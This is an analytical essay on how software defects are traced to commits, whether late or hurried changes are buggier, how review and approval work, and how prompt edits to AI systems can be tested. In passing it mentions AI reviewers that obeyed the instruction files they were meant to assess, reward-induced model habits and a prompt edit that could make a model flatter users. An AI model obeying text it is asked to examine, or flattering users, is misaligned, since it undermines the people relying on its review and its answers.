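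1. Find the commits that fixed bugs, by searching the programmers' notes for words such as "fixed" or for the number of a bug report.
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. Look up which earlier commit last touched each of those lines, and blame that commit unless it came after somebody had reported the bug.

Suppose a fix changes "no more than 128" to "less than 128", and the project's history shows that the old line dates from a commit in March. That commit then counts as the one that introduced the bug.

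SZZ often identifies the wrong commit. Since October 2013, Linux developers have tagged their fixes with the commit that caused the bug, and *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used 76,046 of these fixes to test six versions of SZZ. The programs found only 43% to 58% of the commits the developers had named, and only 40% to 59% of the commits they flagged matched the developers' tags. About 17% of the fixes only added lines, which left SZZ no earlier lines to trace, and over 13% of the bug-causing commits had no file in common with the fix. The tags are also imperfect, and when the researchers checked a sample of 383 by hand, they clearly agreed with about four in five.

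*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes AI agents that search a file's history for text related to the fix. They scored at least nine percentage points higher than all earlier methods on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The studies of late-night and Friday commits used the older methods.

Random errors make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that 20% of morning commits and 30% of night commits contain a bug, and that at any hour the method correctly flags 55% of the buggy commits and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 19% of morning commits and 23.5% of night commits, so a true increase of 50% would look like one of 24%.

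Systematic errors can create an apparent effect where none exists. A large commit leaves more lines for later fixes to touch, so the method labels it as bug-introducing more often, even if its code is no worse. In Eclipse, a programming tool, Śliwerski and colleagues found that bug-introducing changes touched 7.5 files on average, while other changes touched 2.6. If people make larger commits at night or before a release, those commits will look worse simply because they are larger.

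### Commits made after midnight

Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2014), in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*, examined about 307,000 commits to the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the Xorg display server, all open-source projects. They treated any commit with "fix" in its message as a repair, and a check of samples showed that this was right 75% to 87% of the time. The table gives the share of commits that introduced a bug, by the local time of the commit.

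| Project | Midnight to 4 AM | All hours | 8 AM to noon | Night compared with all hours | Night compared with morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 29.4% | 25.6% | 22.6% | 15% higher | 30% higher |
| PostgreSQL | 26.5% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 9% higher | 34% higher |
| Xorg server | 24.1% | 20.3% | 18.0% | 19% higher | 34% higher |

Out of every 100 commits, two to four more were buggy at night than on average, and six or seven more than in the morning. The researchers chose the best and worst times of day after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. The differences remained statistically significant after they corrected their tests for this, but the correction does not reduce the percentages, which may still be too large.

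Neither repair work nor inexperience explains why late-night commits were buggier. The share of commits that were repairs was almost the same at every hour. In Linux, developers with less than two years on the project did make more of their commits between midnight and 2 AM, and about 30% of their commits were buggy, compared with 21% for senior developers. But late-night commits were buggier than morning ones within both groups. The gap of about nine points between junior and senior developers was larger than the gap between night and morning, so who makes a change may matter more than when.

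Eyolfson and colleagues claimed only a correlation. Their percentages do not adjust for the size or difficulty of the commits, and they could not tell who was tired. In *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018), Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues studied working hours in 86 open-source projects and one company. Two thirds of the most active developers kept office hours, while the rest worked mostly from noon until midnight, including at weekends, so a late commit does not necessarily come at the end of a long day. Claes and colleagues concluded that detecting stress from commit times requires comparing each developer with their own usual pattern. Eyolfson and colleagues planned to make the same kind of comparison for bugs.

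The recorded hour also marks different events in different projects. In Linux and Xorg, it is when the author saved the finished change, which may contain a whole day's work. In PostgreSQL, it is when one of 34 trusted developers added the change to the official code, usually after someone else had written it and it had gone through several rounds of public review. The author's tiredness therefore cannot explain most of PostgreSQL's excess of defects at night. Perhaps the trusted developers overlooked more at night, or perhaps they added different kinds of changes then.

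The hour could also matter for reasons other than lack of sleep. Claes and colleagues mention a study of a commercial project in which the most defect-prone hour was 8 PM. They suggest that at 8 PM and in the early morning, people may be finishing a stint of work and want to be done with it. Some of Eyolfson and colleagues' results fit this idea, because PostgreSQL commits were already worse than average from 6 PM to 10 PM, when few people are short of sleep. If the idea is right, an engineer who finishes an edit in the evening could avoid some mistakes by rereading it the next morning before committing it.

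### Fridays and the mix of changes

Friday has a bad reputation among programmers, partly because Śliwerski and colleagues found that changes made that day were the most likely to introduce bugs, both in Eclipse and in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. They called a companion paper *Don't Program on Fridays!* (2005). In Eclipse, 12.2% of Friday's changes introduced a bug, compared with 11.4% over the whole week. In Mozilla, the figures were 46.2% and 41.5%.

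The Eclipse figures are a good illustration of selection bias, because the paper separates repairs from other changes.

| Eclipse | Friday | All days |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that were repairs | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| Repairs that introduced a bug | 23.2% | 23.7% |
| Other changes that introduced a bug | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| All changes that introduced a bug | 12.2% | 11.4% |

Repairs were almost three times as likely as other changes to introduce a bug, and programmers made more of them on Fridays. If repairs had made up only their usual 20.8% of Friday's changes, the Friday rate would have been

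0.208 × 23.2% + 0.792 × 8.7% = 11.7%

The extra repairs thus account for more than half of Friday's excess. A repair made on a Friday was no riskier than one made on another day.

This explanation fails for Mozilla, where repairs made up the same share of changes on Fridays as in the rest of the week. However, 55.6% of Friday's repairs introduced a bug, compared with 45.2% over the whole week. Either people repaired things less carefully on Fridays, or they left the harder repairs until then. Looking at repairs separately from other changes removes one kind of selection bias, but repairs can still differ in difficulty.

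The Friday effect did not appear in other projects. Eyolfson and colleagues found that Linux commits were most likely to be buggy on Mondays and least likely on Sundays, by small margins. In PostgreSQL, Sunday was the worst day, and in Xorg no day differed significantly from the average. More recently, Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?*, a venture firm's analysis of 125,000 kernel bugs, reported that weekend commits were less likely than others to introduce security vulnerabilities, but that those vulnerabilities took 45% longer to fix. The longer delay weakens the evidence for the lower rate, because researchers can only trace bugs that have already been fixed. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, puts the average time to a fix at 2.1 years. If weekend bugs take longer than that, more of them are still undiscovered.

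A team may still have good reason not to release on a Friday if nobody will be at work on Saturday to notice a fault and reverse the change. Waiting would reduce the harm a fault does without making the change less likely to contain one.

Selection can also make changes look safer. Linux has a stable branch for users who want repairs without new features. A change qualifies if it is obviously correct and tested, contains fewer than 100 lines and fixes only one problem. Eyolfson and colleagues found that 20.1% of the 10,518 stable commits were buggy, compared with 25.8% of the rest. This gap is larger than the one between late-night and average commits. Stable commits are repairs too, so the result runs in the opposite direction from the Eclipse one. A small repair with a single purpose may be safer than the average change. The extra care probably helped as well, but the comparison can't be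 used to measure how much, because the rules select for easy changes and small commits are less likely to be blamed for bugs. Eyolfson and colleagues suggest that developers could keep such low-risk work for the hours when they make more mistakes.

### The dispute over late fixes in Linux

The best-known evidence on changes late in a release cycle also comes from Linux. After each version, the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, accepts new features during a merge window of about two weeks. Roughly weekly release candidates follow, from rc1 to rc7 or later, and these are supposed to add only repairs. Meanwhile, developers use a test version called linux-next to let automated systems and a few people try changes they hope to have accepted.

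In May 2018, Sasha Levin, then at Microsoft, told other Linux kernel developers that commits in the release candidates were much worse in quality than those in the merge window (*bug-introducing patches*, Levin 2018). Levin worked on a tool that picks fixes for the stable branch. The data covered versions 4.4 to 4.16, and a commit counted as buggy if a later fix named it as the cause.

Commits from the merge window and the release-candidate period were equally likely to introduce a bug. But merge-window commits changed about three times as many lines, so release-candidate commits had about three times as many bugs per line. Release-candidate commits had also been checked less. Merge-window commits had spent 50% more days in linux-next on average, and far fewer of them had skipped the mailing lists or received no reply there. More than 20% of release-candidate commits were also meant for the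 stable branch, compared with about 3% of merge-window commits, so bugs in release-candidate commits could reach the users who most wanted stability.

The threefold difference holds only if risk is proportional to length, so that a 10-line commit is a tenth as risky as a 100-line one. But even a short change carries some risk, for instance because the author has misunderstood what the code is for. If all the risk were of this kind, late commits would be no worse than early ones. For commits of equal size, the true ratio is probably between one and three.

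Two days later, Levin posted figures for the fixes in version 4.16.

| Stage | Fixes | Average days in linux-next | Fixes for bugs from earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| rc1 | 68 | 27.3 | 40 (59%) |
| rc2 | 147 | 21.4 | 113 (77%) |
| rc3 | 88 | 22.5 | 61 (69%) |
| rc4 | 121 | 18.3 | 79 (65%) |
| rc5 | 40 | 14.7 | 25 (63%) |
| rc6 | 193 | 12.6 | 139 (72%) |
| rc7 | 98 | 8.7 | 72 (73%) |

Time in linux-next fell by about two thirds over the cycle. Of the fixes, 70% dealt with bugs that users of earlier versions already had, so the hurry was not mainly about getting new features to work in time. Tarreau (2018), in *bug-introducing patches*, suggested that many of these bugs came from the previous version, since users wait for a few updates before switching and only then report problems. Levin replied that 57% of all the fixes were for bugs older than version 4.14. Most of those bugs had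 existed for months, and it is hard to see why the fixes could not have waited another two weeks.

When the argument resumed in September, Torvalds (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, accepted that late fixes look worse but attributed much of this to selection bias. Late in a cycle, developers send in a repair only if they think it is critical, and save trivial ones for the next merge window. Critical repairs tend to touch important and subtle code, so they cause more trouble, and they get less testing because nobody wants to wait for them. Torvalds would therefore expect less testing to correlate with more bugs "even if there was absolutely ZERO causality". He also thought that bugs in new features get harder to fix as the cycle goes on, since people find the easy ones first. He allowed that a lack of testing might well do harm too, but did not accept that Levin's figures proved it.

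At Eclipse's rates, this bias could roughly double a week's bug rate even if lateness had no effect. A week containing only repairs would have a bug rate of 23.7%, compared with 11.4% overall. At Mozilla's rates, the same week's bug rate would be only 9% higher than average.

Other developers' habits partly support Torvalds. James Bottomley, who maintained the code for disk drives and similar devices, said in the May discussion that his group holds back fixes after rc5 if most users would not notice the bug. But Geert Uytterhoeven counted 660 commits between rc1 and rc3 of version 4.17, and about 200 of them did not look like fixes. Chehab (2018), in *Bug-introducing patches*, said that more fixes, both critical and non-critical, arrive late in the cycle because developers find most bugs while working on new code. He was describing the fixes he received, and may not have passed them all on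 to Torvalds.

In May, Levin said that the number of bugs per line was the same in every release candidate, which counts against both explanations. The rate should have risen if a lack of testing caused the bugs, because time in linux-next fell, or if selection did, because Torvalds expected late fixes to stand out more as the cycle went on. A constant rate would suggest that repairs differ from new features, but that late repairs are no worse than early ones. However, Levin gave no figures, and by September he was saying that he and Torvalds agreed that patches in later release candidates were buggier.

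Levin also listed five faults that had recently affected users of CoreOS, a version of Linux for servers. Four of them had entered the kernel at rc5 or later, a period that Torvalds put at about a third of the cycle. Torvalds objected that five cases were too few, and that at least one occurred because the stable branch had taken a fix without another change it depended on. If each fault had a one-in-three chance of falling in that period, four or more of the five would do so about 4.5% of the time. The actual probability would be higher, because the stable branch takes a much larger share of its changes from the release candidates than from the merge window, which makes one in three too low.

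Levin's final answer was that the cause did not matter much. If everyone knew that tricky changes arrive in those weeks, the project should handle them better. He asked that every late fix at least be sent to a mailing list and carry the name of someone who had tested it. The extra checking is reasonable, but the cause matters when deciding whether to wait. Two more weeks would help if late fixes are buggy because they skipped two weeks of testing. But if the problems are hard and only show up in heavy use, waiting finds little and leaves users with the original bug.

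### Data that could separate the explanations

Steven Rostedt, another kernel developer, proposed recording how each bug introduced after rc5 was found, according to *Sasha Levin* (2018), a summary of the September discussion. More time in linux-next would probably have caught these bugs before release if the automated systems that test it had found many of them, but not if ordinary users had found nearly all of them. Rostedt expected that users had found nearly all of them. Levin replied that more time in linux-next also gives people longer to read a change, so a count based on automated tests would miss part of the benefit.

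Uytterhoeven and Theodore Ts'o, who maintains one of Linux's file systems, had asked in May for separate bug rates for fixes to bugs from the current cycle, fixes to older bugs and all other changes. Levin posted figures for version 4.16 that included the number of fixes of each kind but not how often those fixes introduced new bugs. Even those rates could combine changes of very different difficulty, as Mozilla's Friday repairs suggest.

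Grouping fixes by the date of the bug report instead of the date of the fix would remove more of the bias, because developers sort repairs into urgent and trivial only after they receive the report. Nobody chooses when a user will find a five-year-old bug, so old bugs reported just before a release should be about as hard to fix as those reported just after one. If the fixes for bugs reported just before a release were still worse, lateness would be the likely reason. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment in which a project delays a random half of its non-urgent late fixes by two weeks and compares the two halves.

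No published study seems to have compared early and late changes of equal size and difficulty. The closest may be a study of Firefox, cited by Claes and colleagues, that covers Mozilla's switch to much more frequent releases. The number of bugs found after release did not increase, although the team faced deadlines far more often. But a shorter cycle also makes each deadline less important, because a change that misses one release can go into the next soon afterwards.

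### From code to prompts and rewards

The night-time results suggest a smaller effect than the invented example used earlier to calculate expected harm, which assumed that lateness doubles the chance of a fault from 5% to 10%. The 9% to 34% increases in Eyolfson and colleagues' data would raise that 5% to roughly 5.5% to 6.7%. The real effect could be larger, because random errors in tracing hide some of it, or smaller, because night commits may differ in ways nobody measured.

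The studies count a commit as buggy only if its fault got past whatever review the project had. Their bug rate is therefore closer to q × m than to q, where q is the chance that a change contains a fault and m is the chance that the checks miss it. This may explain why PostgreSQL had a higher bug rate at night even though the author had often finished the work days earlier. At an AI company, tired reviewers could produce the same pattern as tired authors.

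Tracing would work badly on prompts. Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers add to prompts far more often than they remove anything, and a fix that only adds lines leaves SZZ with no earlier line to trace. The cause may also lie outside the prompt. OpenAI put an instruction about goblins in its coding tool's prompt, but the habit it addressed came from a reward. A tracing program would have found no cause, or would have wrongly picked whichever line of the prompt was next to the new one.

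Counting bugs per line makes even less sense for specifications than for code. xAI blamed three lines for Grok's behaviour in July 2025, and a reversed sign inverted the reward in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. Short edits like these would give any late period a very high defect rate on Levin's measure, whether or not anyone had hurried.

Selection bias, however, is probably stronger for prompts than for the kernel. Late prompt edits are often stopgaps for problems that training failed to solve, and such problems would be hard to fix at any time. A company comparing its late and early prompt edits would need to know why each was made, but developers seldom write this down.

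Prompts are easier to study than code in one respect, because researchers can measure the effect of each edit directly. The old versions still exist, and a company that has kept the model can run the same evaluations on the text before and after every edit. Researchers would not have to wait two years for someone to report a bug, or guess which commit caused it. They could compare late edits with early ones by the same author for the same purpose. This method is impractical for rewards, because testing each past change would mean training the model again.

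## Review and approval before release

Before a change reaches users, a colleague may read it and a committee may have to authorise it. Companies often call both steps approval, but they catch different problems. The colleague looks for mistakes in the code or text itself. The committee, which many large firms call a change advisory board, usually works from a summary of what the change is for, who tested it and how to undo it.

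Review and approval should lower m, the chance that the checks miss a fault, but only if they happen. The edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process. Bypassing it would have been harder if the software had blocked any change that a second person hadn't approved.

### Approval boards

The largest set of figures on approval boards comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved over 90% of the major changes, and some boards had not rejected any changes. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

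A board that approves most changes may still be useful. If one major change in 20 were dangerous, a perfect board would approve 95% of major changes, and staff may drop weak proposals before the board sees them. But these boards were far from perfect, since major changes still caused about 2,600 incidents. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA suspected that boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. Flight control is still useful, because someone who sees every pending edit is more likely to notice a harmful combination than a colleague who reads only one. The length limit in Claude Code, for example, did harm in combination with other prompt edits.

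The FCA's figures also include emergency changes, which resemble late changes because firms often make them without the usual checks. Of these, 1.5% caused an incident, slightly less than average. The FCA thought that people might be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that the low figure might be related to an incident already being open. In that case, a failed repair may prolong the existing incident rather than count as a new one. The 1.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that skipping checks is safe.

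Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Participants in the FCA's workshops said major changes failed because they were complex and hard to split up. However, part of the advantage of smaller releases may come from how the FCA counted. If a firm divides a project into ten releases and one fails, its failure rate is 10%, but if it releases the whole project at once, the same failure makes the rate 100%. Firms with less outdated technology also had more successful changes, and newer systems make frequent releases easier.

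DORA is a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that formal approval by people outside the team is associated with a lower share of failed changes. Such approval did slow teams down, which leads them to release changes in larger, riskier batches. Earlier DORA surveys, from 2014 to 2017, gave the same result on failures, according to a passage from the book *Accelerate* quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

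These are correlations between answers to a questionnaire, and they could hide a real benefit of boards. Companies often set up a board after a run of failures. If the board then reduced a company's failure rate to the average, a survey would find no difference between companies with and without boards.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests. It recommends that boards coordinate teams and settle trade-offs between launch dates and risk. OpenAI faced such a trade-off when it launched GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and a colleague reading the code could not have settled it. DORA also recommends making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies. This would help with late changes too, because a team whose normal review takes half an hour has little reason to skip it on the evening before release.

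### What reviewers catch

Code reviewers mostly address matters other than faults. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified over 1,400 corrections that programmers made to code under review. About three quarters made the code easier to read or maintain, and a quarter changed what the program did. The researchers had considered more than 30 established projects that claimed to review every change, but only two did. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research finding that 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect.

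Reviewers miss many faults. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, traced bugs in Mozilla's code back to their source and found that 54% of 28,127 approvals had let in a bug. This figure is probably too high, because they used the error-prone SZZ method and counted requests for new features as bugs. Calculating m from it would also require knowing how many patches contained a bug before review. If 60 in every 100 did and 54 still did afterwards, reviewers missed 90% of the buggy patches, but if 90 did beforehand, they missed 60%.

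It is also unclear whether more thorough review leads to fewer bugs after release. An earlier, well-known study found that it did, but Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, could not confirm this with the same data or with data from Google Chrome. They looked at the number of reviewers, the length of discussion and how many reviews were rushed, among other measures. None was directly related to later defects once they accounted for factors such as a component's earlier bugs. But Chrome requires a review of every change, so its data can show only the effect of more or less review, not what would happen without any.

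### Large changes and busy reviewers

In Mozilla's records, reviewers missed more bugs when a patch was larger and when they had more reviews waiting. Kononenko and colleagues' statistical model gives rough estimates of both effects. Assuming they used natural logarithms, a 100-line patch was about 23 percentage points more likely to introduce a bug than a 10-line patch. A reviewer with ten requests waiting was only about four points more likely to miss a bug than one with none. The effect of size is probably exaggerated, because SZZ, the method used to trace bugs to the changes that introduced them, attributes too many to large changes. All the factors together explained only 13% of the variation.

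Kononenko and colleagues also expected reviewers to rush urgent patches and miss more bugs in them. In Firefox for Android, reviewers did miss more bugs in the highest-priority patches. The other parts of Mozilla showed no such pattern, so this is weak evidence that urgency makes review less effective.

Reviewers' attention also declines within a single change. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 proposed multi-file changes on GitHub. The odds that a given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file, and so by 60% with ten more files. GitHub lists files alphabetically, and those further down the list were slightly more likely to need a bug fix later (61.5% in 30th place, compared with 56.7% in first). Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which 106 people reviewing code were 64% more likely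 to find a bug in the first file than one in the last.

However, risk was lowest for changes to around ten files, not for the smallest changes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. This matters for prompts because a late edit may be one sentence in one file. Review software normally shows only the changed lines and a few around them, so a reviewer may approve the new sentence without seeing that it contradicts an instruction 800 lines away. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to read the rest of the prompt.

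AI has added to reviewers' workload by writing code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 output had roughly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as in early 2025.

| Share of changes at the company | Before | After |
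|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Yet the share of changes the company later reversed did not rise. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, or human review may have been catching little that would have led to a reversal. He and colleagues warn that reversals are a crude measure, because teams do not reverse every defective change.

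In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company, most of whom use AI for review. Of those who compared their work now with their work before AI wrote code, 47% said it was more common for them to give a change less attention than they wanted to, while 19% said it was less common. More than half found reviewing more draining. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though some may have started using it because their workloads were the heaviest. Only 9% of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been either keener to respond or too busy to.

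In the same survey, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Review is much harder without that explanation, and reviewers of late prompt edits depend heavily on it because the text alone seldom shows why a line is there.

### The caching bug in Claude Code

Some faults are hard to find even with careful reading. The bug that Anthropic shipped in Claude Code on 26 March 2026 came from an attempt to save users money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it instead deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

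The bug got past human and automated reviews, tests, and trial use by staff. Anthropic gives several reasons why nobody noticed it. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a quick test would not include. It also arose where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who read only one part could not have seen the whole problem. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to notice, one of which hid the bug in most sessions run from the command line.

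One of those automated reviews probably came from Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published 17 days before the bug shipped, that it ran the tool on nearly every change. Several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity, which takes about 20 minutes on average. The share of changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers had marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong, though that figure doesn't account for bugs the tool misses.

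Anthropic later ran the tool on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company then began giving its reviewers access to code from additional projects. The result suggests that both a better model and more context can matter, but the test covered only one bug, chosen because it was already known. Anthropic does not say how often it repeated the trial or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug shipped.

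### How much AI reviewers find

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 past changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and criticised their own first drafts, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. Across all the bugs, m for this check alone is therefore about two thirds, though newer models may do better. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could therefore greatly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

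Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people but not decide which changes to accept. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents should replace human reviewers, because human review gives no genuine assurance and becomes a bottleneck as AI writes more code. The evidence from Mozilla supports the claim about assurance, and the company that He and colleagues studied illustrates the bottleneck. But a weak human check justifies adding an AI reviewer, not removing the human one, unless the AI finds nearly everything the person would have found, and for written instructions it doesn't.

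### Reviewing instructions in plain English

The closest evidence on how AI specifications are reviewed comes from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to such files in popular open-source projects. In over 70% of cases, nobody, human or AI, made a substantive comment on the instructions. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only changes that had attracted some comment from another account. In a third of cases, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Most of the edits to instruction files were part of a larger change, so a team could draw more attention to an instruction by submitting it separately.

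Human and AI reviewers commented on different things. Almost a quarter of human comments pointed out something missing, such as a rule or an example that the agent would need. People were also far more likely than AI reviewers to ask whether a rule should exist at all, which is often the most important question about a late addition to a prompt. AI reviewers commented more on spelling and layout.

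Yang and colleagues then gave three AI products 446 of the changes, together with the surrounding project, and counted how many of the 1,912 valid human concerns each product raised.

| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns it also raised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three together | | 6.9% |

The figures do not measure how many other genuine faults the products found. The products were also reviewing whole changes, in which the instructions were often a minor part, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short. A reviewer with a prompt written for this task might do much better. Even so, 6.9% is far below the third of bugs that AI reviewers found in ordinary code. Code can be compared with its specified behaviour, but a person often has to know the project to tell whether an instruction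 is needed.

In several cases, the AI reviewer also loaded the file as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess, a mistake people are unlikely to make. A company that asks a model to check a draft system prompt should therefore tell it to examine the draft rather than follow it, and test whether it does.

AI laboratories presumably review their prompts more carefully than most open-source projects do. Anthropic has built tools to make changes to Claude Code's prompt easier to review and audit. No laboratory has published how many errors its prompt reviewers catch.

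### When a change requires a new assessment

Some rules require a developer to reassess a model's risks after changing it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that have signed the safety chapter must do this when what a model can do or tends to do changes materially, for instance through further training or access to new tools. If the change is deliberate, they must complete the new assessment before releasing it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of one of the most powerful models. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

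Companies' own safety frameworks contain similar tests. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, if the existing safety reports no longer apply.

All three sets of rules deal mainly with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to count. A new reward that makes a model much more capable would probably count, but a sentence added to a system prompt the evening before a launch usually would not, even if it made the model flatter users or write worse code. Whether anyone reviews such a sentence therefore depends almost entirely on the company's own procedures.

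## Testing a change in the time that is left

A reviewer can only predict how a model will respond to a new instruction. Running the model with the instruction tests some of those predictions, but near a launch a team has to choose which tests to run.

### Regression suites

A regression is a fault in something that used to work, and a regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that a team runs after every change to look for regressions. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each task has an input and a criterion for success, each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader decides whether the trial passed. The grader can be a program, an AI model or a person. Programs are fast and consistent but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Models can judge tone, but a team has to check their verdicts against people's.

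The suite contains tasks the system already does well, so nearly all should pass, and a lower score suggests that something has broken. For a customer-service chatbot, it might include a refund request, an attempt to get another customer's address, and a test for every fault that has reached users before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the suite automatically whenever the prompt or the model version changes. The graders check for problems such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

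A test suite also has to check whether the model overdoes a behaviour. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude's app, it included questions that needed a search and questions the model should answer from memory. With only the first kind, a prompt that made the model search for everything would have passed. Likewise, if a late instruction to be more careful makes the model refuse harmless requests, tests that include only dangerous requests won't reveal the problem.

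Graders have faults too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such problems and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%. A team that sees a sudden drop in scores should therefore read some of the failed answers before blaming the prompt.

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, compare groups of related tasks. They argue that one failed task is weak evidence because a model's answers vary, and that one average for the whole suite shows too little about which behaviour changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an overall score for seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though two of them had shifted. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found, in a small manual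 check of several Claude models, that database and login code stayed stable while tasks with structured output changed a good deal.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a team tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to get worse by luck is 64%. A group that looks worse needs a second run on new tasks.

Muse and colleagues also address which tasks to run first. Their program runs a few tasks from each group on the changed system, compares the logs with those of the old version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. On AI agents that repair software, this found the affected groups sooner than a random order did. Nobody has tried it on tone or refusals, but a team can do something similar by hand by running a few tasks from every group, then using the remaining time to test the groups whose answers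 changed most.

### Removing lines one at a time

An ablation of a system prompt uses the same suite to find out what each line does:

1. Run the suite several times with the full prompt, to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed.
2. Remove one line and run the same tasks.
3. Compare the results task by task, and read the answers that changed.
4. Put the line back and remove the next one.
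5. Retest any line that seemed to matter, on tasks not used so far.

The last step guards against chance results. If each line of a 39-line instruction file, the median length among the files Chakrabarti tracked, were tested separately, about two lines would seem to matter at the 5% level even if none did. The results of an ablation also depend on which evaluations are used. Anthropic discovered the harm from Claude Code's length limit only when engineers ran a broader set.

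A full ablation of 39 lines with 600 tasks takes 23,400 trials, not counting repeats. Testing one late line takes only two versions of the prompt, with and without it. If a batch of 16 late edits has caused a fault, the team can remove half of them, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the group that must contain the cause. That takes four rounds instead of 16, provided a single edit caused the fault and each round gives a reliable result.

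### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the old prompt passes 70% of a set of hard tasks and the new one would pass 67% in the long run. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall, known as the power of the test, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the prompts are equally good. If each version answers its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

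Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for 5% and 80%. The result is 7.85 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,800 tasks. Even with that many tasks, the team would miss the fall one time in five, so m, the chance that the checks miss a fault, would be 0.2.

The number drops if both versions answer the same tasks, because neither can get an easier set by luck. It then depends on d, the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails:

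n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True fall from 70% | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both, if d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 620 |
| 3 points | 3,800 | 1,700 |
| 1 point | 33,000 | 16,000 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied an equivalent formula to 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Using the same tasks for both models cut the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15, about the same as in the table. Two versions of one prompt may agree more often than two different models do, which would reduce the number further.

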